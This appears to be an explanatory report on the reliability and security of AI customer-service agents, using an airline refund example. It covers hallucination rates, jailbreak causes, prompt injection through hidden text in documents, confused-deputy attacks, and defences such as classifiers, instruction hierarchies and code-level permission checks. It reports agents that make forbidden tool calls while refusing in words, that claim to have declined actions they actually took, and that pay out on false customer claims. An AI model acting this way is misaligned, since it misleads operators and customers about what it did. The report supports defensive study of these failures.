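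The evidence suggests that a model's abstentions contain useful information about whether it can answer correctly, even if the model has no access to truth in any deeper sense. In tests of Google's Gemma 27B, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that abstentions followed the model's internal confidence. Gemma generally answered unless its confidence was below 38.6%, and it abstained more often when the instructions set a higher threshold. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that, in all sixteen combinations of model and question set, the model abstained more often on questions it had answered wrongly than on those it had answered correctly. The paper's title is still a warning against taking a model's stated confidence at face value.

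A language model that can't answer every question correctly could still avoid false answers by declining to answer some. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can give the correct answer to every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply to the objection that no training could eliminate hallucination by noting that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else. The practical difficulty is how often people will accept that response. Kate Soule, who works on IBM's Granite models, says in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that a model that always says "I don't know" is not very useful.

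The claim about incentives has weaker support than the mathematics. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the theory includes both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but doesn't separate them empirically. The consistency-check experiment shows that accuracy scoring would count against one safeguard, but not how often developers have rejected safeguards for that reason or how much hallucination would disappear if they changed the tests.

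The proposed remedy also has a practical limit. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. An operator could put one in the system prompt but would still have to check that the agent follows it.

### Current hallucination rates

The best recent models differ enormously in how often they give a wrong answer when they don't have the right one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 benchmark of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, defines the hallucination rate as

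$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The formula leaves out correct answers, so these rates are not shares of all answers.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, 68%. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, is 46, so it gets about 22% of all questions wrong. That makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Carbon's figures imply that it gets about 59% right and only 5% wrong. An operator worried about false answers might prefer Carbon, even though Fable knows more of the answers. But a low hallucination rate alone is not enough, because a model can achieve one by hardly ever answering. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for a small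 model called MiniCPM5-1B.

For the effect of search, the clearest comparison is HalluHard, a benchmark from February 2026 by researchers in Switzerland and Germany. It consists of three-turn conversations that start from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, the results were:

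| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 60% | about 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the kind of error that remains with search is still informative. On the research questions, search reduced Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%, but its rate of claims that the cited source did not support was still 29.5%, down from 83.9%. A link to a real page on the airline's website is therefore weak evidence that the agent has described the page correctly.

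Google's FACTS benchmark also shows higher accuracy with search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 scored 55.8% on questions answered from memory and 77.7% on the search part. The two parts use different tasks, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of search alone.

### What an operator cannot calculate

An airline cannot use the singleton formula to calculate its agent's error rate. The formula applies to base models, but the airline's model has been post-trained, which can change both its calibration and how often it abstains. The airline also doesn't know the singleton rate of the training data. Even if it did, its customers' questions about refunds would be distributed differently from the training text.

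The theory also gives all errors equal weight. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym matters less than a false capacity limit for a lift. For the airline, a wrong departure time could make a customer miss her flight, while a wrong meal option might do her little harm. The theory cannot predict which of these errors an agent will make, whether its mistakes will favour the customer or the airline, or how many customers will act on them.

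An operator has to measure how often its own system gives false answers, using its own documents and its users' actual questions. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports a rate of 12% for a tool connected to patients' electronic records. That figure might not hold at another hospital, where the records and the doctors' questions would be different.

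## Why guardrails can be bypassed

Developers also use post-training to make models refuse harmful requests and follow their operators' rules, and this doesn't always work either. Operators therefore add other guardrails, a general name for measures that keep an agent within its rules. An airline has five layers to work with:

| Layer | How it works | What it can enforce | What it cannot enforce |
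|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. | General norms, such as not helping to build weapons | The airline's own refund conditions |
| System prompt | The operator writes its policy into the text that the model processes at every step. | Any rule that words can express, most of the time | Any rule with certainty |
| Classifiers | Other models scan messages and replies and block what they flag. | Bans on content that is recognisable from the text | Rules that depend on outside facts, such as whether a customer bought insurance |
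| Permission checks in code | An ordinary program tests each tool call before running it. | Any condition that the program can look up | What the agent tells the customer |
| Human approval | An employee confirms risky actions. | Rules that need judgement | Careful review of thousands of cases a day |

In the refund case, only the system prompt enforces the insurance rule. A check that reads the booking record would block the refund whatever the customer wrote. But the agent could still tell her that she can claim the fare back within 90 days.

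### Conflicts and gaps in safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two causes of jailbreaks in *Jailbroken* (2023). The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and to be safe, and they penalise it for refusing harmless requests. Some requests bring these aims into conflict, and the model may then comply when it should refuse. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a harmful request that looks like an innocent educational question.

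The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to answer kinds of harmful request that it never learned to refuse. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy* refines both ideas by looking at which domains of language each stage of training covers, but it describes the specific reasons for failure as poorly understood. The two causes help explain a jailbreak after it has happened, but they don't predict how often a particular model will fail.

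Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a weakness that is easier to measure. They compared models before and after safety training, using 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written. At each position $k$ in an answer, they measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

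Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far, and a value of zero means the two models make the same predictions. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so safety training had mostly changed how replies begin.

A second experiment showed why this is enough to pass an ordinary safety test. The base version of Llama-2-7B, without safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues made it start each reply with a short apology and refusal, the figure fell to 2.1%. A model that starts with a refusal usually keeps refusing, because that is how such texts normally continue.

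Qi and colleagues trace the shallowness of safety training, which mainly affects the first few words of a reply, to the training examples. People who write model refusals refuse from the first word, and they don't naturally write answers that start to comply and then stop. Reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises the model's own replies, doesn't correct this, because a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the harmful continuations that would be penalised. Qi and colleagues suggest that this shallowness also helps explain why further training on harmless material can weaken a model's safety, which matters to an airline that wants to train a model on its own chat records.

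To fix this, they added training examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which made the model more robust to several common attacks. Later work supports both their explanation and the possibility of a fix. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples and found that this suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard training, with the effect lasting well into the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state signals harm more strongly as a harmful answer gets longer, most clearly at the special tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. So the model's internal state may contain useful information about harm even while the model continues the answer.

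Qi and colleagues tested small models that are now old, and their results concern dangerous content. Refusing to refund an uninsured ticket is different because the model has to derive that refusal from the system prompt.

### What classifiers add and cost

A classifier can block a harmful reply even if the model's own training has failed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 ordinary ones, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

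*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces both drawbacks. It first runs a probe, a simple calculation on the model's existing internal activations, which adds almost no computation. The probe monitors every conversation and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a separate classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. The system combines the probe's and classifier's scores to decide whether to block the reply.

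In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries, and its computing overhead was 3.5% of the earlier generation's. The improvement in false refusals is smaller than the 0.38% figure for the earlier generation suggests, because Cunningham and colleagues measured an earlier-generation system themselves and found that it refused 0.073%. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the new system and found one high-risk vulnerability.

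These classifiers screen only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few airline customers have a legitimate reason to discuss those, so blocking such content inconveniences few people. Dishonest refund requests would be much harder for a classifier to detect, since a lie about insurance can read exactly like the truth.

### Refusals that don't carry over to tools

An agent can refuse a request in its reply and still carry it out. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models from late 2025 and early 2026 forbidden requests in regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. The tools were mock-ups, and a program recorded every forbidden call. One version of the system prompt told the model to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool. Even with this prompt, the model made a forbidden call and then refused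 in its final reply in 219 runs, or about 5%.

Some of these models may have looked at the data before deciding to decline. This is less serious than it sounds if the call only reads a record that nobody else sees. But if the call is a write action, such as a refund, the money has already gone by the time the model declines.

The wording of the system prompt strongly affected how often models made forbidden calls. GPT-5.2 avoided them in 73% of runs when the prompt stressed safety, but in only 16% when it encouraged tool use. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 95% and 74%, though much of its advantage came from using tools less often. With a neutral prompt, in runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. These lower figures are probably more relevant to an airline's agent, which has to use tools to be useful.

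Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, put matched versions of the same harmful request to five open models, with and without tools. They then calculated

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

The result ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Safety reminders in the system prompt reduced it from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. The versions with tools also mentioned the tools by name, so the wording may explain part of the gap.

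Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause and identified an internal signal associated with refusal. In four of the five models, it was weaker in the tool setting than in chat. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the models called no tool. When they still called one, the call was unsafe at least 80% of the time. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than whether it chooses a safe action, so strengthening it is a poor way to protect an agent that has to carry out tasks for customers.

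A more dependable response is to check the tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira used their own software to block forbidden calls and remove personal data from tool results. With a neutral prompt, the share of runs in which the model made a forbidden call and revealed personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models still attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, so the problem would return if an operator removed the check.

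### Instructions and data in one stream

Since the model receives the policy, the customer's messages and any attached letter as one sequence, developers label each part with its source. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these labels. They trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. They used identical passages of web text under different labels, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the label.

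The researchers then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening. On average, it rated the model's own reasoning 85% likely to be reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when everything carried the user's label. The model's internal representation depended on the style of the text and very little on its label. In a separate test of agents, injected instructions succeeded more often when the probes registered this confusion more strongly.

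This may explain why a line of white text in a customer's letter can affect a refund. If the line reads like an instruction from someone with authority, the model may follow it even though a label marks it as part of a document. Ye and colleagues argue that models that score well on injection tests have often learned to recognise familiar attacks, which doesn't help much against new ones.

One response is to train models to rank instructions by source, an approach known as the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's ranking, which puts the system message first, then the developer, the user and finally the tools. The model should start with all possible responses and go down the list, narrowing the set $\mathcal{B}$ to responses that satisfy each new set of instructions $\mathcal{C}$:

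$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if at least one response remains} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the airline's policy rules out a refund and the customer demands one. The agent can't satisfy both, so it should ignore the demand. But if the customer asks for an answer in French, the agent can do that without breaking the policy.

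Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between higher- and lower-ranking instructions, which an attacking model wrote during the training. The share of tests in which the model followed the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, averaged over 16 benchmarks. Preference for its answers fell modestly. In ordinary chat, evaluators preferred them to those of an older model, o1, 66% of the time, down from 71%, and a separate user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The model didn't become noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests.

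An instruction hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, but it doesn't establish whether a user's factual claims are true. A model could follow the hierarchy perfectly and still pay a customer who falsely says "I bought insurance", unless it checks the booking.

Other researchers change the model's architecture. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes Instructional Segment Embedding, which adds trainable priority information to the numerical representation of the input. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) tested this method and three other defences against injection. On average, models followed injected instructions 24 percentage points less often with segment embedding and 50 points less often with a training method called SecAlign.

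All four defences also made models suppress legitimate content more often. One of them, DefensiveTokens, increased failures to process a text faithfully by as much as 42 points. An airline's agent could, for example, summarise a customer's letter and leave out her request for a refund, and a security test that counts only blocked attacks would score that omission as a success.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

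*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) says that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable protection. It recommends restricting agents so that untrusted text they have read cannot trigger any consequential action.

The best-known way to do this is Willison's dual-model pattern. As *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) explains, a privileged model has access to the tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. With the doctored letter, it might work like this:

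1. The privileged model plans the steps: get the customer's reason from the letter, look up the booking, and apply the refund rule.
2. The quarantined model reads the letter and extracts the reason, "illness".
3. The software stores this answer as a variable. The privileged model can refer to the variable by name but can't see its content.

The white text could make the quarantined model extract the wrong reason, but it couldn't add a step to the plan. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called CaMeL that goes further by tracking which values depend on which others and checking the operator's rules whenever the agent calls a tool. This is a form of information-flow control, which treats anything derived even partly from untrusted data as untrusted (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026).

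That paper, like earlier work on these designs, assumes that the user is trustworthy. This is reasonable for a traveller's personal assistant, which works for her and needs protection from malicious emails. But an airline's agent deals with customers who may be attackers themselves. If the airline treats everything they write as untrusted, the strictest version of the rule would prevent a customer from cancelling her own flight.

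Even where the assumption holds, the loss of usefulness can be severe. In tests of *SPA* (2026), an agent that makes its whole plan before acting, information-flow control eliminated the last four successful attacks in 949 runs, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The added failures usually occurred because the plan passed untrusted output from one tool to another that accepted only trusted values.

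*APPA* (2026) tries to avoid this by giving the agent approved ways to continue after a block, such as inspecting untrusted data in a separate context. The agent completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, and no attacks succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The tasks differed from those in *SPA*, so the gap between the two papers' results doesn't measure how much the recovery methods help.

Isolation can also be slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL and a similar system took roughly ten to a hundred times as long as an unprotected agent, while classifiers added little or no delay. A good design can fail when somebody adapts it to a new setting. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and another control, Progent, to agents that work through a command line. Neither adaptation measurably reduced attacks, and the Progent version lowered task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usable data.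 *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations.

### The confused deputy

An airline's agent usually has more rights than the customer it is talking to. It can open any reservation and refund any ticket, whereas she is entitled to deal only with her own. A confused deputy is a program with such rights that somebody induces to use them on behalf of a person who lacks them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) expresses the condition as

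$$(\text{user}, \text{resource}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (\text{agent}, \text{resource}) \in R$$

where $R$ is the list of who may access what. In its example, an employee who may not open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which does have access, provides it. The airline equivalent is a customer who gives a stranger's reservation number and receives the stranger's itinerary.

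The problem is much older than language models, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that traditional programs apply fixed rules to explicit commands, whereas an agent may receive the harmful request inside an email or document and makes a probabilistic decision. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of the person instructing them.

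The remedy is to decide outside the model whether each action is allowed. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes between giving an agent a tool and authorising a particular use of it. A refund tool may reject an amount written in letters, but that check doesn't establish whether this customer should receive this amount. The paper examines the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. None of the three checks the values in each call against the operator's rules by default, although developers can add such a check.

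His own control, ScopeGate, allows a call only if the tool is on an approved list, the restricted values are permitted, the amount is below a ceiling, and any required safeguard against repeated payments is in place. In his tests, it blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, as well as 29 from a model that adapted after each refusal. It allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to rule out a false-refusal rate of even 20%. An earlier version let through an invalid amount, so code of this kind needs testing too.

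The operator still has to choose the right rules. A refund on an uninsured ticket could pass all of ScopeGate's tests if it went to the customer's own card and was below the ceiling. To stop it, the airline would have to write the insurance condition into the code and have the code read the insurance status directly from the booking system. If the model supplies the status in its tool call instead, a customer who misleads the model also gets past the check.

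*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a simulated shop whose policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless tried to refund a credit-card purchase to a PayPal account. With a check on the order's actual state in place, the agent refused and transferred the customer to a human.

Checks like these need little computing time. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), a set of defences that included limits on each agent's privileges added 225 milliseconds, or 4.7%, to a task involving six agents. The larger expense for an airline is probably turning a long written policy into code and updating the code whenever the policy changes.

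### Honest and fraudulent requests that look identical

Code can check a condition only if the relevant fact is on record. The airline knows whether a customer bought insurance but not whether she is ill, and an honest customer and a fraudulent one can send the same message claiming to be ill.

*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) includes a test case in which a customer's order history can both help and mislead an agent. The customer asks for a refund of $152.27 because the shop sent the wrong product. Her message is consistent with fraud, a mistake or a valid complaint. Her history shows 15 returns in 30 orders, which looks suspicious, but all 15 were exchanges for a different size. The correct decision is to approve the refund, but an agent that looked only at the return rate would reject an honest customer.

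Sometimes the operator needs new evidence. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) reports interviews with merchants and platform workers who handle claims supported by AI-generated images. One platform worker said that people who fake a picture usually can't produce several more pictures and videos on request. Merchants also offer an exchange instead of a refund, because fraudsters tend to insist on money. These are practitioners' impressions, not measured detection rates, and asking for more pictures and videos will become less useful as image and video generators improve. Both methods also make extra work for honest customers.

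A person can review claims that remain uncertain. In the same interviews, a platform worker described automatically approving some refunds of up to 20 yuan (about 3 US dollars), while merchants' staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject suspected fakes involving high-stakes products. However, *APPA* notes that mandatory human approval makes an agent less useful and causes approval fatigue, in which people confirm requests without examining them properly. Attackers can also bypass the approval step, as Microsoft's testers did.

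An airline could send only large or unusual illness claims to its staff. The staff would have more time for each case, but smaller false claims would go through. If the airline sent them every claim, customers would wait longer and the staff might start approving claims without reading the medical evidence.

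## Benchmark tests of ordinary service requests

Most customers make honest requests, such as changing a flight or returning a pair of shoes, and an operator needs to know how often its agent will handle them correctly. The best-known family of customer-service benchmarks began in 2024 with τ-bench, by Yao and colleagues, which also supplied the airline policy in the refund case.

### How the tests work

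In each τ-bench task, the agent has a policy, a database and tools, and it serves a customer played by a language model with private instructions about what the customer wants. The agent can't see these instructions, so it has to ask the customer for details or look them up. According to *Lost in Simulation*, the agent passes only if its replies contain every fact the task requires and the database ends in the single correct state. The original set has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

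The database check is quick and requires no judgement, but it is a weak test of refusals. If the agent should decline to refund an uninsured ticket, the database should end up unchanged, so an agent that misunderstood the request and did nothing would also pass.

Several later benchmarks extend this design. In 2025, τ²-bench added telecom support tasks in which the customer can also act on the shared system. τ-Trait varies the simulated customer's personality, and τ³-bench covers telecom, airline, retail and banking tasks.

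*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on customer service for a bank. The bank's rules are spread over 698 documents, which the agent has to search. The documents also mention 51 tools that the agent doesn't have at the start, and it can't use one until it finds the right page. An average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. The simulated customer partly follows a script. For example, if the agent freezes all three of her debit cards, she says she has found one in a jacket pocket.

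### Scores in late 2026

Recent scores for all four domains appear in Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 three times on each test task from τ³-bench, with the standard simulated customer:

| Domain | Average success rate | Tasks solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 86.7% | 78.0% |
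| Telecom | 81.5% | 70.4% |
| Shop | 78.4% | 57.4% |
| Bank | 33.3% | 19.3% |

GPT-5.4 was not the best model in the study. In telecom, GLM-5.2 averaged 95.1% and Qwen3.7-Plus 94.4%, while Claude Sonnet 5 averaged only 69.8%. The study doesn't include the newest flagship models, so the current best scores may be higher.

The banking domain is much harder than the others, and poor search explains only part of the difficulty. In the original tests by Shi and colleagues, the best agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded 25.5% of the time. Giving each model exactly the documents it needed raised the best score to only 39.7%. Putting all 698 documents into the prompt worked worse than searching, with a best score of about 12%.

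Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failed runs and grouped the explanations. In about 23% of cases the agent searched badly or made an unwarranted assumption, in 14.5% it missed how the bank's products affect one another, and in about 5% it did things in the wrong order. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit, but the bank rejects any increase while a dispute is pending. Many agents handled the requests in the order she made them, filing the dispute first.

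In another 4%, the agent believed the customer without checking, so no jailbreak was needed. One customer says that the bank has approved all her disputes and asks for the money. The system still lists a dispute as under review, but many agents pay her anyway.

### Succeeding every time

τ-bench also reports pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent trials of the same task. An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent that handled a request correctly once will do so again.

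Suppose an airline tests one request eight times and the agent gets it right six times. Its success rate is 75%. To estimate pass^4, consider every group of four trials that could be drawn from the eight. There are 70 such groups, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 15/70, or about 21%. For a benchmark with $T$ tasks, $n$ trials of each and $c_t$ successes on task $t$, the estimate is

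$$\text{pass}^k \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\binom{c_t}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Counting groups avoids the bias in the simpler calculation, $0.75^4$, which gives about 32%. That figure would be correct if the agent's true success rate were exactly 75%. But a rate measured in eight trials will sometimes be too high and sometimes too low, and overestimates raise its fourth power more than underestimates lower it, so the result is too high on average.

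If an agent handles the same request once a day with a true success rate of 75%, its chance of going five days without a failure is about 24%, and its chance of going thirty days is about 0.02%. It would need a success rate of about 99.8% to have a 95% chance of going thirty days without a failure.

For agents with the same success rate, pass^k shows how the failures are distributed. If 1,000 customers contact an agent with a 75% success rate, about 250 of them will get a bad result whatever its pass^4 is. One such agent might always handle three-quarters of the request types correctly and always fail on the rest, which gives a pass^4 of 75%. Another might have a 75% chance of success on every type, which gives a pass^4 of 32%. The airline can identify the first agent's weak spots by testing and send those requests to its staff, but with the second agent, any request might go wrong.

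Real agents fall in between. In the bank tests, one version of GPT-5.2 had an average success rate of 24.7% and a pass^4 of 13.4%. If every task had been equally difficult for it, its pass^4 would have been only 0.4%. It must have been quite dependable on a few tasks and very unreliable on many others, which is better for an operator than either figure alone suggests.

### Is reliability improving?

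In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on airline tasks from τ-bench and the GAIA set of general assistant tasks, running each task five times. One of their twelve measures is outcome consistency. Each task scores $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and the agent's consistency is the average score over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The request that succeeded in six of eight trials would score 0.25. Because an agent that fails every task gets a perfect score, the measure is informative only alongside the success rate.

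Consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers turned off random sampling wherever a model allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and the load on the provider's servers. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly on GAIA and moderately on τ-bench.

The agents coped well with technical faults such as tool errors, but many were sensitive to wording. Rabanser and colleagues give "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as an example of rephrasing that should make no difference. An airline that tests each request in only one wording could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well its agent performs.

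A language model also searched the airline conversations for broken rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones, and serious violations were rare. But progress has been uneven, so an operator that upgrades to a more accurate model may not get a more consistent one.

### Steps that agents leave out

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) checks the sequence of tool calls instead of the final database, because an agent can skip an identity check and still leave the database correct. One of its manuals covers buying office equipment. If the requested monitor is in stock, the agent must look up the inventory and then assign someone to collect it from the warehouse, and it must not create a purchase order.

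GPT-5.4 turned six manuals into tasks with checks like these. Because the model could misread a manual, it also wrote a separate formal description of the rules, and a logic solver searched for sequences of calls that one version of the rules allowed and the other did not. The benchmark includes 285 of the 703 generated tasks.

Six models attempted every task five times, and none came close to full compliance. Together they failed 10,895 checks, 76% of them because the agent never made an expected call. The missing call was either one that the rules required or one that another step had to come before or after. Weaker models tended to make changes before looking anything up.

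Some of these calls were made but with the wrong details, such as another customer's order number, which the program also counts as missing. Anand and colleagues count failed checks, so one skipped lookup can appear several times. Still, the result suggests that an airline could add another check in code to block a refund until the agent has retrieved the booking.

### Stopping and asking

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell when they shouldn't act. It uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail. The agent should act in one version, but in the other it should decline or ask for clarification because of a problem such as a missing fact, a contradiction or a broken tool. It scores only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random whether to act has an expected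 score of at most 25%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, getting 59.5% of pairs right. Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%, but the two models had different weaknesses. Gemini was right 90.5% of the time when it should act and 65.4% of the time when it should stop. Opus was right 76.5% and 79.0% of the time, respectively. An airline that lets its agent issue refunds might prefer Opus, while one that uses its agent only to answer questions might prefer Gemini.

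On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% of the time when they should have stopped. Models that completed the normal version of a task were no better at recognising when to leave the altered version alone, and if anything were slightly more likely to get it wrong.

When they should have stopped, the models did one of four things:

- In 59.9% of runs, they clearly declined or asked a question.
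- In 19.7%, they carried on as if nothing was wrong.
- In 17.8%, they took no harmful action but never said that they had stopped, so a customer might wait for a refund that isn't coming.
- In 2.6%, they took the action and then claimed to have declined it.

The last group is small, but it includes some of the worst outcomes. Seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before pointing out that her instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Cartagena and Teixeira found the same mismatch between words and actions when they tested forbidden requests, but here it occurs in response to legitimate ones.

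Looking things up first does not reliably prevent these failures. When the problem emerged only during the task, 74% of the failing agents had already received a tool result that revealed it. Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between acting and stopping is too large and widespread to be due to chance.

*HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for help when they need it. The researchers removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could request these facts through a tool that answered only questions about missing information. When given all the facts, the agents solved 75% to 89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 4% to 24%.

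To measure the quality of the questions, Trinh and colleagues combine two figures. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that were relevant, and recall is the share of missing facts that it obtained:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent gets a low score if it asks fifty questions to find four facts, or if it never asks any. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the missing facts, while GPT-5.3-Codex obtained only 14%. Claude's failures often had a different cause. It sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

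An airline would see fewer failures than these figures suggest. The researchers kept only tasks that models could hardly ever solve without asking, and a model could fail by missing one fact out of four, whereas many airline requests lack only a reservation number. Training may also fix the problem. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones. It then asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming.

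Neither benchmark tests whether a customer-service agent hands a conversation to a human worker at the right moment. An agent could be good at a related skill, such as asking a customer which of her two reservations she means, and still keep a distressed traveller in the chat too long.

### Long and difficult conversations

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent makes each tool call correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will complete ten calls without a mistake about 82% of the time. For the longest bank task, which needs 33 calls, the figure would be 51%.

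Customers also make a task harder when they reveal what they want bit by bit. To find the customer behaviour that most hinders an agent, Xie and colleagues started with the standard simulated customer. They had a language model analyse the agent's failures and rewrite the customer's instructions, for example so that the customer volunteered less information. They kept a new version if the agent did worse and the task was still solvable. After many rounds, they tested the most damaging version on new tasks.

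GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 81.5% to 56.2% on telecom tasks, from 86.7% to 76.7% on airline tasks, and from 78.4% to 71.6% on retail tasks. Across seven models and four kinds of task, the median fall was 22.9 percentage points. The most troublesome customers gave little information, added requests one at a time, or asked for a single step and waited, but they were not especially rude. Agents facing them often relied on an unverified report or stopped before considering everything the customer had mentioned. Emotional customers reduced GPT-5.4's success rate less, with falls ranging from zero on retail tasks to 9 percentage points on airline tasks.

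Another part of the study used Lost-in-Conversation, a benchmark by Laban and colleagues that tests how performance changes when users reveal their intentions over several turns. On its mathematics problems, GPT-5.4 succeeded 89.9% of the time with the standard user and 56.2% with the difficult one. The share of problems it solved in all three runs fell further, from 79.1% to 25.0%. GLM-5.2 barely changed, going from 84.5% to 83.7%, so a large loss is not inevitable. Both users hold a conversation, so the comparison measures the effect of how the information arrives rather than the number of turns.

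The difficult customers are close to a worst case, because the researchers searched for them. The size of the effect also depends on which model plays the customer, which was GPT-5.4 in the main tests. When DeepSeek V4 Flash or Claude Sonnet 5 used the same instructions, the fall in telecom shrank from 25.3 points to less than 5. An airline can use these tests to choose which customer behaviour to try on its own agent, but not to predict how much worse the agent will do with real customers.

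### Simulated customers and real people

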